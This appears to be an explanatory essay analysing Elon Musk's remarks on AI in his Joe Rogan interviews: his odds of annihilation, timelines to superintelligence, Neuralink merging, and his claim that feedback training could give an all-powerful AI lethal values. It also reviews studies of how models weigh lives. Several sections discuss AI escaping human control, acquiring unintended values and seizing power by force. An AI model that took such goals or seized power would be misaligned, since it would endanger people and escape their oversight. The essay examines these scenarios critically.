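# Elon Musk on AI, Grok and OpenAI in his Joe Rogan interviews, 2023–2025

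## The interviews, and what Musk told Rogan in 2018

Elon Musk runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. He co-founded OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, and Neuralink, which develops brain implants. In 2023 he founded his own AI company, xAI. Joe Rogan, an American comedian and mixed-martial-arts commentator, has hosted *The Joe Rogan Experience*, a podcast of long, mostly unplanned conversations, since 2009. Musk first came on the show in September 2018. By the end of October 2025 he had appeared seven times, and AI came up each time.

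Rogan's show topped Apple's list of the most popular podcasts in the United States in 2025 and came third in 2026 (Stern, 2026, *Joe Rogan Dethroned as Apple Podcasts Reveals Most Popular Podcasts of 2026*). Musk's October 2025 episode drew nearly 2 million views in its first 24 hours (Smart, 2025, *Elon Musk Claims 'Straight, White Men' Could Be Executed By AI*). Episodes with Musk run from about two hours to more than three, far longer than a television interviewer would give the head of an AI company to talk about his industry and his competitors.

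Rogan is curious and voices doubts, particularly about whether governments can handle AI, but he seldom asks Musk for evidence or returns to an answer that didn't make sense. Musk's 2018 interview took place during a crisis at Tesla, and Tangermann, in *The Most Far-Out Statements From Elon Musk's Wide-Ranging Interview With Joe Rogan*, found it odd that the subject never came up. The interviews are therefore good evidence of what Musk believes, or wants people to think he believes, but a poor test of whether he is right.

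Superintelligence here means AI more capable than any human. Musk treats AI smarter than all humans combined as a further level, which he expects some years later. Grok is xAI's chatbot, which people can use inside X, the social network Musk bought when it was called Twitter.

Musk's circumstances changed a great deal over the four most recent episodes, and so did the share of the time he gave to AI.

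| Episode | Date | Musk's position | How much concerned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| #2054 | 31 October 2023 | Founder of the new company xAI | One subject among several |
| #2223 | 4 November 2024 | Campaigning for Donald Trump | A brief passage |
| #2281 | 28 February 2025 | Head of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort | A minor part, though it includes his odds and dates |
| #2404 | 31 October 2025 | Out of government | Two long stretches, at least 40 minutes in all |

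The 2023 interview came a day before Musk appeared at the British government's AI Safety Summit, as the Chinook Observer's *Elon Musk reveals his greatest fear about artificial intelligence* (2023) noted. He returned to the show the day before the 2024 presidential election. The great majority of that episode was about the campaign and current events, according to *Joe Rogan #2223 (2024)* on Musk Wiki, a site that collects his statements. Musk Wiki's *Joe Rogan #2281 (2025)* reports that government spending and media bias took up much of the February 2025 episode. By October 2025, the blurb for The Joe Rogan Experience's *#2404* (2025) listed his companies but no government role.

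### September 2018: out of human control

Episode #1169 went out live late on Thursday 6 September 2018. The month before, Musk had announced a plan to take Tesla private and dropped it 17 days later, which brought him a subpoena from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and a string of lawsuits. Fortune's *Weed, Flamethrowers, and AI* (2018) describes him sipping whiskey and taking one drag on a joint of tobacco and marijuana. The joint got most of the attention, and within days TimesLIVE's *Don't blame the dagga* (2018) complained that people had missed some sobering predictions about AI because of it.

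Those predictions are the baseline for what Musk told Rogan in later interviews. xAI was still five years away, so he had no chatbot to promote, but he did have Neuralink, and his comments reflected that.

Rogan brought up AI after 13 minutes, by Tangermann's count, and asked whether it was one of Musk's main worries about the future. In the transcript published by The Singju Post, Musk said it was, but less than before, "mostly due to taking more of a fatalistic attitude". He didn't think AI had become safer. He had spent years asking people to slow AI down and regulate it, and had raised the issue with Barack Obama, with Congress and at a meeting of all 50 state governors, but had decided that the effort was futile. Musk said that Obama listened, but that no one seemed to grasp where the technology was heading.

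Musk was fatalistic about control but agnostic about the result. He thought AI was "not necessarily bad", but certain to end up outside human control. He called humans the "biological bootloader" for AI, after the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. As people built progressively greater intelligence, the human share of the total would become very small. "It could be terrible and it could be great," he said, and compared the moment to the event horizon of a black hole, past which nobody outside can see. He gave no odds for either outcome. In 2025, when he was offering odds freely, he still told Rogan that nobody would ever control superintelligence, but Smart quotes him adding that it matters how people build it and which values they instil.

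In 2018 Musk described an AI's character as mostly unplanned. He said people collectively program the AI by feeding Google and the social networks questions, answers and pictures, which carry their primal drives, including hate and fear. He called the result largely "our id writ large". This was an early, vague version of the worry about training that he later made specific, but he didn't yet describe anyone choosing what to train the AI on.

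Musk also told Rogan that evening that he would "rather be optimistic and wrong than pessimistic and right", because pessimists make themselves miserable. This is a reason to prefer an optimistic mood, and it gives no information about how AI will turn out. Listeners who heard him put a percentage on a good outcome some years later have reason to wonder how much this preference influenced the number.

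### Weapons, seat belts and regulation

Musk said it would be very tempting to use AI as a weapon, and that people would do so. He thought the most likely danger on the way to "serious AI" was humans using it against each other.

Musk had been urging politicians to start modestly, with a government committee that would first gain insight into AI. Once its members had got up to speed, they could propose some rules, and oversight would come later. He used seat belts to argue for starting early. Normally, he said, a new technology injures or kills people, there is an outcry and an investigation, and regulation arrives years later. Car makers successfully fought seat-belt rules for what he thought was more than a decade, although the numbers were extremely obvious, and many people died in the meantime. He said that regulating AI ten years after it became dangerous would be too late.

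The seat-belt story shows that regulators are slow and that an industry can make them slower. But Musk's argument also depends on AI's harms being irreversible, and the story doesn't support that, because the seat-belt rule came late and still protected everybody who drove afterwards. Delay would be fatal only if people couldn't recover from the first really serious AI accident, or if AI improved so fast that rules never caught up. Musk agreed with Rogan that an AI would be able to improve itself, which is a reason to expect rapid improvement, but he didn't develop the point.

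The argument is also hard to reconcile with his prediction about weapons. If people use AI to hurt each other before they lose control of it, the usual damage and outcry will give regulators something to react to while there is still time. Perhaps Musk thought the interval would be too short, but Rogan didn't ask. Rogan said he wanted Musk, not the government, to handle AI, and Musk pointed out that he had no power to regulate other companies.

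By 2021 Musk was proposing an agency instead of a committee. He told Rogan that AI needed something like the Federal Aviation Administration or the Food and Drug Administration, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Elon Musk Talks Auto Safety and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. Rogan doubted that a government agency could do the job. Musk conceded that companies sometimes capture their regulators, but said they are more likely to capture a body that the industry runs itself. He said a regulator has to be able to tell Facebook, Google or his own company, Tesla, that something is not okay, or at least report its findings to the public. He also said that a significant risk would remain even with a regulator, and that the good still outweighed the bad.

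This position is firmer than the one he took in 2018, and not obviously fatalistic. He also had a general dislike of regulation, which he voiced more loudly over time. In 2021 he said government should do as little as possible beyond refereeing. By November 2024 he was comparing America's many rules to the million little strings that held Gulliver down, according to Musk Wiki, though he was talking about government as a whole, not AI.

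### How much humans think about chimps

In 2018, Rogan feared that an AI would see people launching missiles and polluting everything, much as people see chimpanzees at war, and wonder why it should keep them around. Musk asked in reply how much humans think about chimps. The answer was "Not much. Very little," though Rogan claims to talk about chimps on every episode.

The point is better than the joke suggests. Chimpanzees have lost most of their habitat because humans wanted the land for other things, not because humans hate them or have passed judgment on their wars. On this view, an AI with its own aims and enough ability to pursue them could be a disaster for people without any malice. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, Musk says that once *Homo sapiens* became much smarter than the other primates, it pushed them into small corners of the world, including zoos, and adds, "that's one possible outcome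 for us".

The comparison is imperfect because people make AI and have at least some say in its goals, whereas chimpanzees had no part in making humans. Much of the disagreement among researchers about how dangerous AI is concerns how much say people have, and the comparison doesn't settle that.

### Merging with AI, and the bandwidth argument

Musk proposed that people merge with AI if they can't control it or count on its attention. He told Rogan that this scenario seemed "probably the best for us", and that Neuralink's purpose, from a long-term existential standpoint, was to make it possible.

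Musk's reasoning started with the brain, which he divided into the limbic system, or primitive brain, which handles drives and emotions, and the cortex, which thinks. He said the cortex is much smarter but spends most of its effort keeping the limbic system happy, and that he had never met anyone who wanted to be rid of either. AI could be a third layer that works with the cortex in a similar partnership. He argued that this layer already exists in a crude form, since a phone has perfect memory and calculates instantly, and that people with phones are already cyborgs without noticing it.

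The arrangement is slow because people put information out through their thumbs, though they can take in pictures quickly. Musk called the link between a person and their devices a "tiny straw" that has to become a "giant river". With enough bandwidth, he argued, the AI part wouldn't go its own way, and if billions of people had such a link, the future would follow from the sum of what they wanted. He said cost wouldn't keep anyone out, because a person with superhuman cognition could easily earn back the price.

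In May 2020, Musk told Rogan that a person's output is 100 bits per second, and he called that figure generous (Rev, *Joe Rogan Elon Musk Podcast Transcript May 7, 2020*, 2020). A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. Computers exchange billions of bits per second. If a computer is a million times faster than a person, a round figure Musk used, then waiting ten seconds for a human to answer would be like waiting nearly four months. This is why he said that, for a computer, talking to a human would be like talking to a tree.

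Musk also softened the claim in the 2020 conversation, now calling symbiosis "optional". When Rogan suggested that people would need it to survive, Musk disagreed and said it was for people who wanted to be along for the ride. He said even a benign AI would leave everyone else behind, because they would be too dumb to follow it. He still thought the bigger worry was AI that had become "decoupled from human will".

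There is now a decent case that the straw was never the main problem. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) treats Neuralink's vision as a leading example of the belief that faster interfaces will speed up human expression, and argues that expression probably won't speed up much, if at all. It draws on a survey by Zheng and Meister, who found that people handle about 10 bits per second of task-relevant information across typing, movement, perception and memory. This counts only choices that change the outcome, such as which key a typist hits, but not how hard. A very fast typist manages around ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives about 10 bits per second.

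If choosing what to say next is the slow part, a higher-bandwidth connection would add little speed. More electrodes would still help people with damaged nerves and reduce errors for everyone. But Zheng and Meister suggest, half in jest, that typing through a Neuralink with an enormous number of channels might be about as fast as talking on the phone. Jiang adds that all these measurements come from people using their ordinary bodies. People might think faster than their bodies can express, but nobody yet knows by how much.

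An implant could read more than 10 bits per second out of a brain. Much of the extra output would be words the person had considered and rejected, or impulses they were holding back. Jiang argues that none of this counts as the person's expression until they confirm it, which is slow again. The extra bandwidth therefore seems to me the wrong kind for Musk's purposes.

 Merging was supposed to keep AI tied to human will, and signals that nobody has endorsed are not will.

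A perfect connection also wouldn't guarantee that the third layer, the AI, serves its user. The cortex serves the limbic system because the two evolved together in a body where neither survives without the other. An AI layer that a company has trained has no such history with its user, and a fast link would make it as easy for the AI to steer the user as the reverse.

*Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a pro gamer* (Ma, 2024) shows that Musk still gave symbiosis with AI as Neuralink's long-term goal in August 2024. In 2020 he guessed that something close to a whole-brain interface might exist in 25 years, or about 2045. In February 2025 he told Rogan to expect AI smarter than all humans combined around 2029 or 2030. By his own estimates, that AI would arrive about fifteen years before people could merge with it.

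## The odds of a good outcome and the arrival of superintelligence

In 2018 Musk told Rogan that AI could turn out terrible or great, without giving odds. In November 2024, Rogan said that AI would wipe out a large number of occupations, and Musk wondered how people would find meaning in life once machines did everything better. He said that was still a long way off and that AI was "80% likely to be a good outcome", then "maybe 90", according to Sportskeeda, a sports news site that reports on the podcast. He then talked about the personal robots that everyone would own, like C-3PO in *Star Wars*.

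In February 2025, Musk again put the chance of a good outcome at 80%, and Sportskeeda quotes him as saying there was "Only 20% chance of annihilation". He expected the future of AI to be "either super awesome or super bad" and, according to Musk Wiki, added that it wouldn't be "something in the middle".

Musk talked about AI for much longer in the October 2025 episode of The Joe Rogan Experience, but he was vaguer about the risk. He said there were "a lot of ways this movie can end", and he put the probability of the "Terminator scenario", named after the films in which machines make war on humanity, at "not 0%".

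That phrase fits a risk of 1% as well as a risk of 60%, so it can't show whether he had changed his mind. He probably hadn't, because he had used a percentage and a similar phrase together before. The Spectator's *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us* quotes him at an investment conference in Riyadh in October 2024, giving a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI "goes bad" and also saying "The chance is not zero." Between February and October 2025, the number of possible outcomes he described did change, from two to many.

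### What a 20% chance of annihilation can mean

AI researchers call a number like this a p(doom), for probability of doom. It measures how strongly a person believes something, and nobody can calculate it from past cases because nobody has built a superintelligence before. People usually judge such numbers by calibration, meaning that about one in five of the things a forecaster calls 20% likely should happen. Weather forecasters get a result to check every day, but nobody would be left to check Musk's forecast if the outcome he gives a 20% chance happened.

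Musk gave Rogan no period for his estimate of the risk of annihilation, and the period makes an enormous difference. If the risk is the same every year, a 20% chance of annihilation works out at about 4.4% a year over five years, 2.2% over ten and 0.2% over a century. An annual risk of 4.4% would justify stopping almost anything, while governments routinely leave annual risks of 0.2% to their successors. Musk was more specific in a 2025 television interview with Senator Ted Cruz, who asked about annihilation by killer robots. The Spectator quotes his answer as "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent", in five to ten years. If he meant the same period on Rogan's show, a 20% chance would mean an annual risk of about 2.2% to 4.4%.

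Musk is equally inconsistent about which event the odds describe. In Riyadh he gave 10 to 20 percent to AI going bad in general, and a few months later he gave the same figures to annihilation. Annihilation is only one bad outcome, so the general risk should be higher unless every bad outcome kills everyone, which Musk doesn't believe. When he gave Rogan the 20% figure, he also described an all-powerful "woke nanny AI" that executes people for misgendering someone, and called it "a miserable outcome". Most people would presumably survive under such a regime by watching what they said. Yet 80% for a good outcome and 20% for annihilation add up to 100%, which leaves no room for bad outcomes that people survive. Either he was using "annihilation" to mean any bad outcome, or his total for bad outcomes should be above 20%.

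Musk also never told Rogan what he was assuming when he gave the 80% figure. He may have assumed that AI companies carry on as they are, or he may have already counted the good he expects xAI to do. If he included xAI, the odds without it would be worse, which would be an argument for the company. He also didn't show how he reached the figure, such as by listing the ways things could go wrong and the chance of each. Without a time period, a defined event or a method, the estimate is best read as a rough statement of his attitude, which is that things will probably be fine but there is a serious chance they won't.

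Even a rough 20% is alarming, with or without the word "only" in front of it. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-five chance of killing everyone means an expected 1.6 billion deaths. Rogan seems to have been more alarmed than Musk. Sportskeeda reports that a few weeks later he brought up the figures with the comedian Andrew Schulz and said that even 20% made him nervous.

Musk's calm may have little to do with the odds. In July 2025, at the launch of xAI's model Grok 4, he said AI would most likely be good for humanity. *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025) quotes him as adding that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to a bad outcome, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". He also called the speed of progress "in some ways a little terrifying". His curiosity is an equally good reason for going ahead whether the chance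 of a bad outcome is 20% or 50%, but it is a personal reason, and the rest of humanity hasn't agreed to it.

### When AI overtakes one human, and then all of them

Musk's dates are easier to check than his odds. In 2024 the futurist Ray Kurzweil told Rogan that AI would match any person by 2029, and called this prediction conservative. Musk said on X that it was too slow, in a post that Sportskeeda quotes. That April he gave similar dates to Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, in an interview covered by Fortune (2024). He gave Rogan his next forecast in February 2025, and Fortune (2026) reports another from January 2026.

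| When | Smarter than any one human | Smarter than all humans combined |
|---|---|---|
| X post, 2024 | "next year" | By 2029 |
| Tangen interview, April 2024 | "around the end of next year" | Within five years ("every human on earth", in Fortune's paraphrase) |
| Rogan, February 2025 | "by maybe next year or a couple years" | "around 2029 or 2030" |
| January 2026 | No date quoted | "by 2030", and he was "confident" |

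The later date has hardly moved in two years, but the nearer one slipped from 2025 to 2026 or 2027 within about ten months. Musk was now selling AI through Grok, and Fortune had warned that his forecasts are often premature, especially for things he is trying to sell. He had been promising self-driving Teslas for years and once expected SpaceX to fly to Mars by 2024, and the Cybertruck arrived more than two years late.

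In October 2025 Musk told Rogan that the phone would become a screen and a speaker with as much AI on board as possible, connected to a larger AI on a server. Together, the two AIs would generate whatever picture and sound the user was likely to want. There would be no operating systems or apps, and AI would produce most of what people watched or listened to. He expected this to happen in "five or six years", which would be 2030 or 2031.

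Musk's prediction about phone apps is oddly modest next to his other dates, because the last apps would disappear at about the time AI became smarter than all humans combined, or a year later. According to Sportskeeda, he said in November 2024 that AI and robots would do tasks better than people in 15 to 20 years, around 2039 to 2044. That is roughly a decade after his date for AI smarter than everyone combined. Robots and factories take time to build, but an AI that clever should be able to speed up the work, and Musk didn't explain what would delay it for ten years.

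### The dates as they look in December 2026

Whether AI is smarter than the smartest human depends on the task. At the Grok 4 launch, Musk said the model was smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously. Three months later, the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. On that evidence, Musk's 2024 forecast that AI would be smarter than the smartest human by the end of 2025 was wrong.

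His February 2025 forecast looks more accurate. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the same index. That is a large rise in about a year, though the model still fell short of the professional on more than half the projects.

AI has gone much further in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis posted by djbinder on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, looked at the 100 most-discussed open problems. It counted 32 resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four. This may be the closest AI has come to outdoing all humans combined, though only in one field, and it happened about three years before Musk's date.

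*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, had given one reason why AI's performance might differ between fields in this way (Patel, 2025). It argues that AI companies were building in skills one at a time, such as using a web browser or Excel, by training models on tasks with verifiable results, and that a system close to learning as a human does wouldn't need this. Such training suits mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, better than freelance work, where a client's satisfaction is harder to check.

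Patel's forecast has since moved much closer to Musk's. In July 2025 the Limitless Podcast reported that Patel put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can, at 60% by 2040. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of progress in mathematics. Musk's dates are still earlier, since he had put his first milestone, which is close to matching the best expert in every field, in 2026 or 2027 and expects the second by 2030.

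Ege Erdil, a researcher who co-founded a company that aims to automate all work, has given later dates. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil forecast that AGI would take another three decades. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published in November 2026, Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Erdil saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029.

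Events and other forecasters have moved toward Musk's view, though his forecast is still among the earliest. His prediction that AI will be smarter than the smartest human by 2026 or 2027 already looks right for parts of mathematics. For it to hold for work in general, AI would have to improve a lot in the year that remains.

### Universal high income and the question of meaning

In October 2025, Musk told Rogan that the American government was paying more in interest on the national debt than it spent on its military, and that cutting waste would only postpone bankruptcy. He said the only way out was for AI and robots to increase economic output massively. Rogan asked what would happen to the people whose jobs they took.

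At first Musk said there would be plenty of jobs, just different ones. He gave the example of banks, which used to fill buildings with people called computers, who did sums on paper all day and had to find other work when electronic computers arrived. He said AI would do the same to desk work, only much faster, calling it a "supersonic tsunami" that would take over digital jobs "like lightning". Answering phones and processing email would go first. Jobs that involve "moving atoms", such as plumbing, welding, cooking and farming, would last much longer.

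Less than five minutes later he said that working would eventually be optional. The story about the banks doesn't support this. The human calculators found new work because people still did some things better than machines, and many of those things were desk work. If AI does the desk work and robots later do the rest, the next group will have no new jobs to move to. People would then need some other way to live, and Musk's answer is "universal high income", under which anyone can have whatever goods and services they want. He called this the "benign scenario" and expected "a lot of trauma and disruption along the way".

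Employment data offer a limited check on the early part of this prediction. A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026), found that white-collar employment in the United States had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. That is the order Musk predicted, but not the lightning speed. The gap comes from people employers never hired, and the report names AI only as a possible cause. Something else probably started the decline, since it began about five months after ChatGPT's release, when agents that could finish a real project were still years away.

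Musk gave much less detail about the later part. When Rogan asked what steps would lead to universal high income, Musk explained why he had decided to build his own AI. He didn't say who would own the robots or how people who owned none would get a share of what the robots made. Fortune noted in January 2026 that he hadn't suggested how people without jobs would feed and house themselves, though he had previously called for a universal income to cover those needs. Very productive machines make it possible to give everyone a high income, but someone still has to distribute it through taxes, shares or some other arrangement. Taxes would depend on government, which Musk compared in the same Rogan episode to "the DMV at scale", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

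Some things would still be scarce in Musk's good future. The national parks would remain and the Amazon rainforest would stay unpaved, but robots can't make more of either. If a million people want the same view of a lake, some of them will have to go without it, however cheap the houses are.

Musk said cheerfully that if everyone does get whatever they want, capitalism will have produced the communist utopia, because "fate is an irony maximizer". He recommended the Culture novels by the Scottish writer Iain Banks as the "least inaccurate version of the future". Rogan, who had earlier imagined people playing golf all day, said he had never thought about the future this way before.

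Musk raised the question of meaning himself in November 2024. When Rogan asked him a year later what people would live for, Musk said, "I don't know how to answer the question about meaning." A few minutes later he said he hoped people could find meaning outside their work. Rogan pointed out that plenty of rich people already spend most of their time on things they enjoy, and Musk agreed.

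## How Musk says training could make an AI dangerous

Musk, who puts the chance of annihilation by AI at 20%, has changed his explanation of how it could happen. In 2018 he thought an AI would absorb humanity's drives more or less by accident. Since 2023 he has told Rogan that the people who train an AI will pass on bad values, and that a powerful AI will act on them. Between 2023 and 2025 he changed his account of which values those are and how they would lead to disaster.

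### October 2023: the extinctionists

In the 2023 episode, Musk claimed that some environmentalists are "extinctionists" who see humanity as a plague on the earth. His example was Les Knight, founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whom the New York Times had interviewed the year before. If such people program an AI, Musk said, "its utility function will be the extinction of humanity". A utility function scores outcomes, and the AI is built to maximize that score.

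The Independent's *AI could pose existential risk if it becomes 'anti-human'* (2023) reports Musk's view that Knight's philosophy is prevalent in San Francisco and that some people at technology firms think similarly. They could program it into an AI "implicitly", without meaning to, which he called the biggest danger. The AI might then conclude, as Knight had, that having no people would be better than having eight billion, and "engineer that outcome".

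Knight wants people to stop having children voluntarily, and the movement has "voluntary" in its name. An AI that adopted this philosophy would presumably campaign for smaller families. It would turn to mass killing only if it kept the goal of human extinction but dropped the objection to force, and Musk didn't explain why it would do that. As evidence that AI was already heading this way, he said that ChatGPT was "pretty woke" and would write a poem praising Joe Biden but not one praising Donald Trump. That is a fair complaint about political balance, but it is weak evidence that an AI would try to kill everyone.

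Virgin Islands News Online's *Musk warns AI could lead to human extinction* reports Musk's warning alongside a remark by Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then Meta's president of global affairs. Clegg said people shouldn't let "speculative, sometimes somewhat futuristic predictions" crowd out more immediate challenges. The Chinook Observer quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a researcher who co-wrote the White House's AI Bill of Rights, as saying "There's no science in X risk", meaning existential risk. He also said that some people who talk about it believe it, while others use it as a ploy.

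Clegg was talking about AI predictions in general, and Venkatasubramanian had spoken in September, weeks before the episode, so neither was really answering Musk. Both complained that present harms deserve the attention, which could be true even if Musk was right about how an AI might go wrong.

### 2025: from a rule about manners to extinction

By 2025, Musk was arguing that the "woke mind virus", his pejorative for progressive ideas on race, gender and diversity, could make an AI dangerous even if nobody wanted humanity gone. He gave Rogan a short version of this argument in February and a full one in October, according to the transcript of The Joe Rogan Experience.

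In Musk's account, the problem starts with the internet, which supplies the text that AI models learn from and is already full of these ideas. Human tutors then ask the model questions and mark its answers as good or bad, which changes its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. If the tutors reward diverse pictures and punish the rest, he says, the model will make every picture diverse. It will also treat misgendering, or referring to someone as the wrong gender, as worse than nuclear war if they teach it that nothing is worse than misgendering.

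If an AI with this ranking became all-powerful, it could decide to eliminate all humans so that nobody could be misgendered. A rule that everyone must be diverse could also lead it to kill people. Musk said the AI would then execute him and Rogan, a line that Smart used in a headline. Rogan said it was all terrible and dystopian but "also hilarious".

This argument is better than the one from 2023 because it explains how people who don't want to hurt anyone could build an AI that kills people, but it also has more steps that could be wrong.

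### What human feedback training does

A chatbot begins as a model trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. At that stage it can continue almost any document, including a hateful one, and isn't reliably helpful. The company usually trains it on examples of good answers before starting human feedback training.

In the standard version, the model writes two answers to the same question and a person picks the better one. After many thousands of such choices, the company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. It gives each answer a score r, and the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

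P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a one-point lead means about 73%. The company then adjusts the chatbot to write answers that score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior.

Musk's description is roughly right. Raters' choices change the model, and raters follow guidelines the company writes. If the guidelines or the raters lean one way politically, the chatbot will probably lean that way too.

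Musk misunderstands what the reward is for. Raters score answers, and a model that earns high scores for using people's preferred pronouns has learned to write those pronouns, which doesn't mean it has acquired the goal of reducing misgendering in the world at any cost. The same raters would give a very low score to an answer that proposed killing everybody to spare people's feelings, so the training he describes pushes against the outcome he warns of as well as towards it.

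That doesn't make the training safe, because raters see only a sample of what a model can do, and it may learn something they never intended. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) warns against confusing a reward model with the chatbot's own values, but also argues that large models form coherent values that nobody chose. If that is right, Musk has reason to worry about the values a model acquires in training, whatever their politics.

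### Gemini's historical pictures

Musk's best evidence was an episode that embarrassed Google in February 2024. People asked its chatbot Gemini for pictures of the American founding fathers and of popes, and by Musk's account they got diverse women. He said that, whatever anyone thinks popes should look like, all of them have in fact been white men.

Google turned off Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, wrote in a company blog post that month that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests. Raghavan said Google hadn't wanted Gemini to create inaccurate historical pictures.

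Musk told Rogan that he had called Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to ask why Gemini was lying to the public about history. According to Musk, Hassabis said that his team had made the AI and another Google team had reprogrammed it to show only diverse women "and to prefer nuclear war over misgendering". The last phrase sounds much more like Musk than Hassabis, and only Musk has given this account to Rogan's audience. Musk called Hassabis a friend who means well.

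Musk and Raghavan agree that Google's own tuning caused the pictures and that the aim was diversity. They disagree about intent, since Musk says Google programmed the AI to lie, while Raghavan describes a rule that lacked exceptions. Raghavan's version fits Musk's larger argument better, because it shows a sensible-sounding instruction producing nonsense in cases Google hadn't thought of.

The Gemini example fits his other claims less well. Musk said that forcing an AI to believe a lie can drive it crazy, but Gemini's pictures don't show that the model believed anything about popes. He also said the bias is still in the programming and the AI has just learned not to show it. But if a separate team added the behaviour after Hassabis's team had built the model, it should have been one of the easier things to remove.

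### Misgendering and nuclear war

Musk said that ChatGPT and Gemini had both, at one point, rated misgendering Caitlyn Jenner as worse than a nuclear war that kills everyone. Jenner, a former Olympic champion and transgender woman, disagreed. Musk blamed the answer on what he calls the "woke mind virus".

Another possible cause is that companies train chatbots heavily not to insult people, while hardly anyone asks them to weigh an insult against the end of the world. The question resembles a request to approve of an insult, so the model may refuse it without comparing the two outcomes. This is a worrying defect in a system that has to make decisions, but one silly answer doesn't show that a model ranks misgendering as the worst possible outcome.

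Researchers have tried to find such rankings by asking models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, did this with 50 outcomes and five models. The list included nuclear war, mass extinction and a cure for Alzheimer's disease, but not misgendering. The models' rankings of these world events were the most stable of any category, which Trhlik and colleagues attribute to the extreme outcomes.

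The last step in Musk's story also requires an AI willing to use force. Mazeika and colleagues scored outcomes by how much power each would give an AI, and found that larger models tended strongly to reject power that depends on physical force, though some capable models were exceptions. The models were only answering questions and had no opportunity to seize power, so the finding is mild reassurance at best.

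### The study of how models weigh lives

In October 2025 Musk told Rogan about a researcher who had tested how AIs value different people's lives. Musk believed ChatGPT had valued the life of a white man from Germany at a twentieth of the life of a black man from Nigeria. He said Grok was the only AI that valued lives equally.

Musk named no source, but he was probably combining two. The first, *Utility Engineering* (February 2025), asked models to choose between two outcomes, such as saving a number of lives in one country or another, by replying with only "A" or "B". It asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, then fitted a score to every outcome so that the scores predicted the choices.

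To turn scores into exchange rates, they fitted a curve for each country, U(N) = a ln(N) + b, where N is the number of lives. One Japanese life has the score b(Japan), because ln(1) is zero. The number of American lives with the same score is therefore

N = e^((b(Japan) − b(US)) / a(US)).

In the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o, one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives. Nigerian lives ranked highest and American lives lowest, with a ratio of roughly 20 to 1 between them. German lives ranked third from the bottom.

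The formula can make a slight preference for one country look enormous if the number of lives saved has little effect on the model's score. For example, if saving ten times as many lives raises the score by only one point, a one-point gap between two countries becomes an exchange rate of 10 to 1, and a two-point gap becomes 100 to 1.

*Utility Engineering* also can't be the source of Musk's result for Grok. Most of its experiments included Grok-2, but its country figures are for GPT-4o and compare nationalities, not races. The race figures come from *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates* (Arctotherium, 2025), a follow-up in which a blogger used a similar method on newer models and asked about saving people from terminal illness.

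| Model | How it valued white lives |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A twentieth of nonwhite lives, with the other groups almost equal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | An eighth of black lives and an eighteenth of South Asian lives |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 white lives equal to 8 black or 5.9 South Asian lives |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Almost the same as GPT-5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Almost the same as GPT-5 |
| Grok 4 Fast | About equally with other lives |

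Musk seems to have taken the nationalities from the GPT-4o results, and the races and Grok's good result from Arctotherium's follow-up. Both sources contain a ratio of about 20, so they are easy to mix up. Arctotherium did find that Grok 4 Fast was the only model tested that treated races and sexes roughly equally. Arctotherium thought xAI had done this deliberately and urged the company to publish its method.

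Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Utility Engineering* and directs the Center for AI Safety, has advised Musk's company xAI on safety since 2023. This connection can't explain the result favorable to Grok, which came from the blogger.

### What happens when a model may decline to choose

These experiments require the model to state a preference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested GPT-4o on pairs of the 11 countries from *Utility Engineering*, using two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, GPT-4o favored some countries over others. When "No preference" was added as a fifth option, it chose that for every pair.

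This seriously weakens the claim that GPT-4o values Nigerians above Americans, but doesn't refute it. Mazeika and colleagues had expected a model to deny favouring anyone if asked outright. They also checked for indifference by asking each question in both orders. A model with no preference often answers "A" every time, which this method counts as an even split, so the countries come out equal. GPT-4o's answers still ranked the countries unequally. Both results could hold if the model has a slight preference that appears only when it must choose. That would matter in software that ranks patients for treatment and never allows a tie, but very little in a conversation.

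Other models also prefer not to choose, as GPT-4o does. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends". When asked directly what they preferred, the models gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time.

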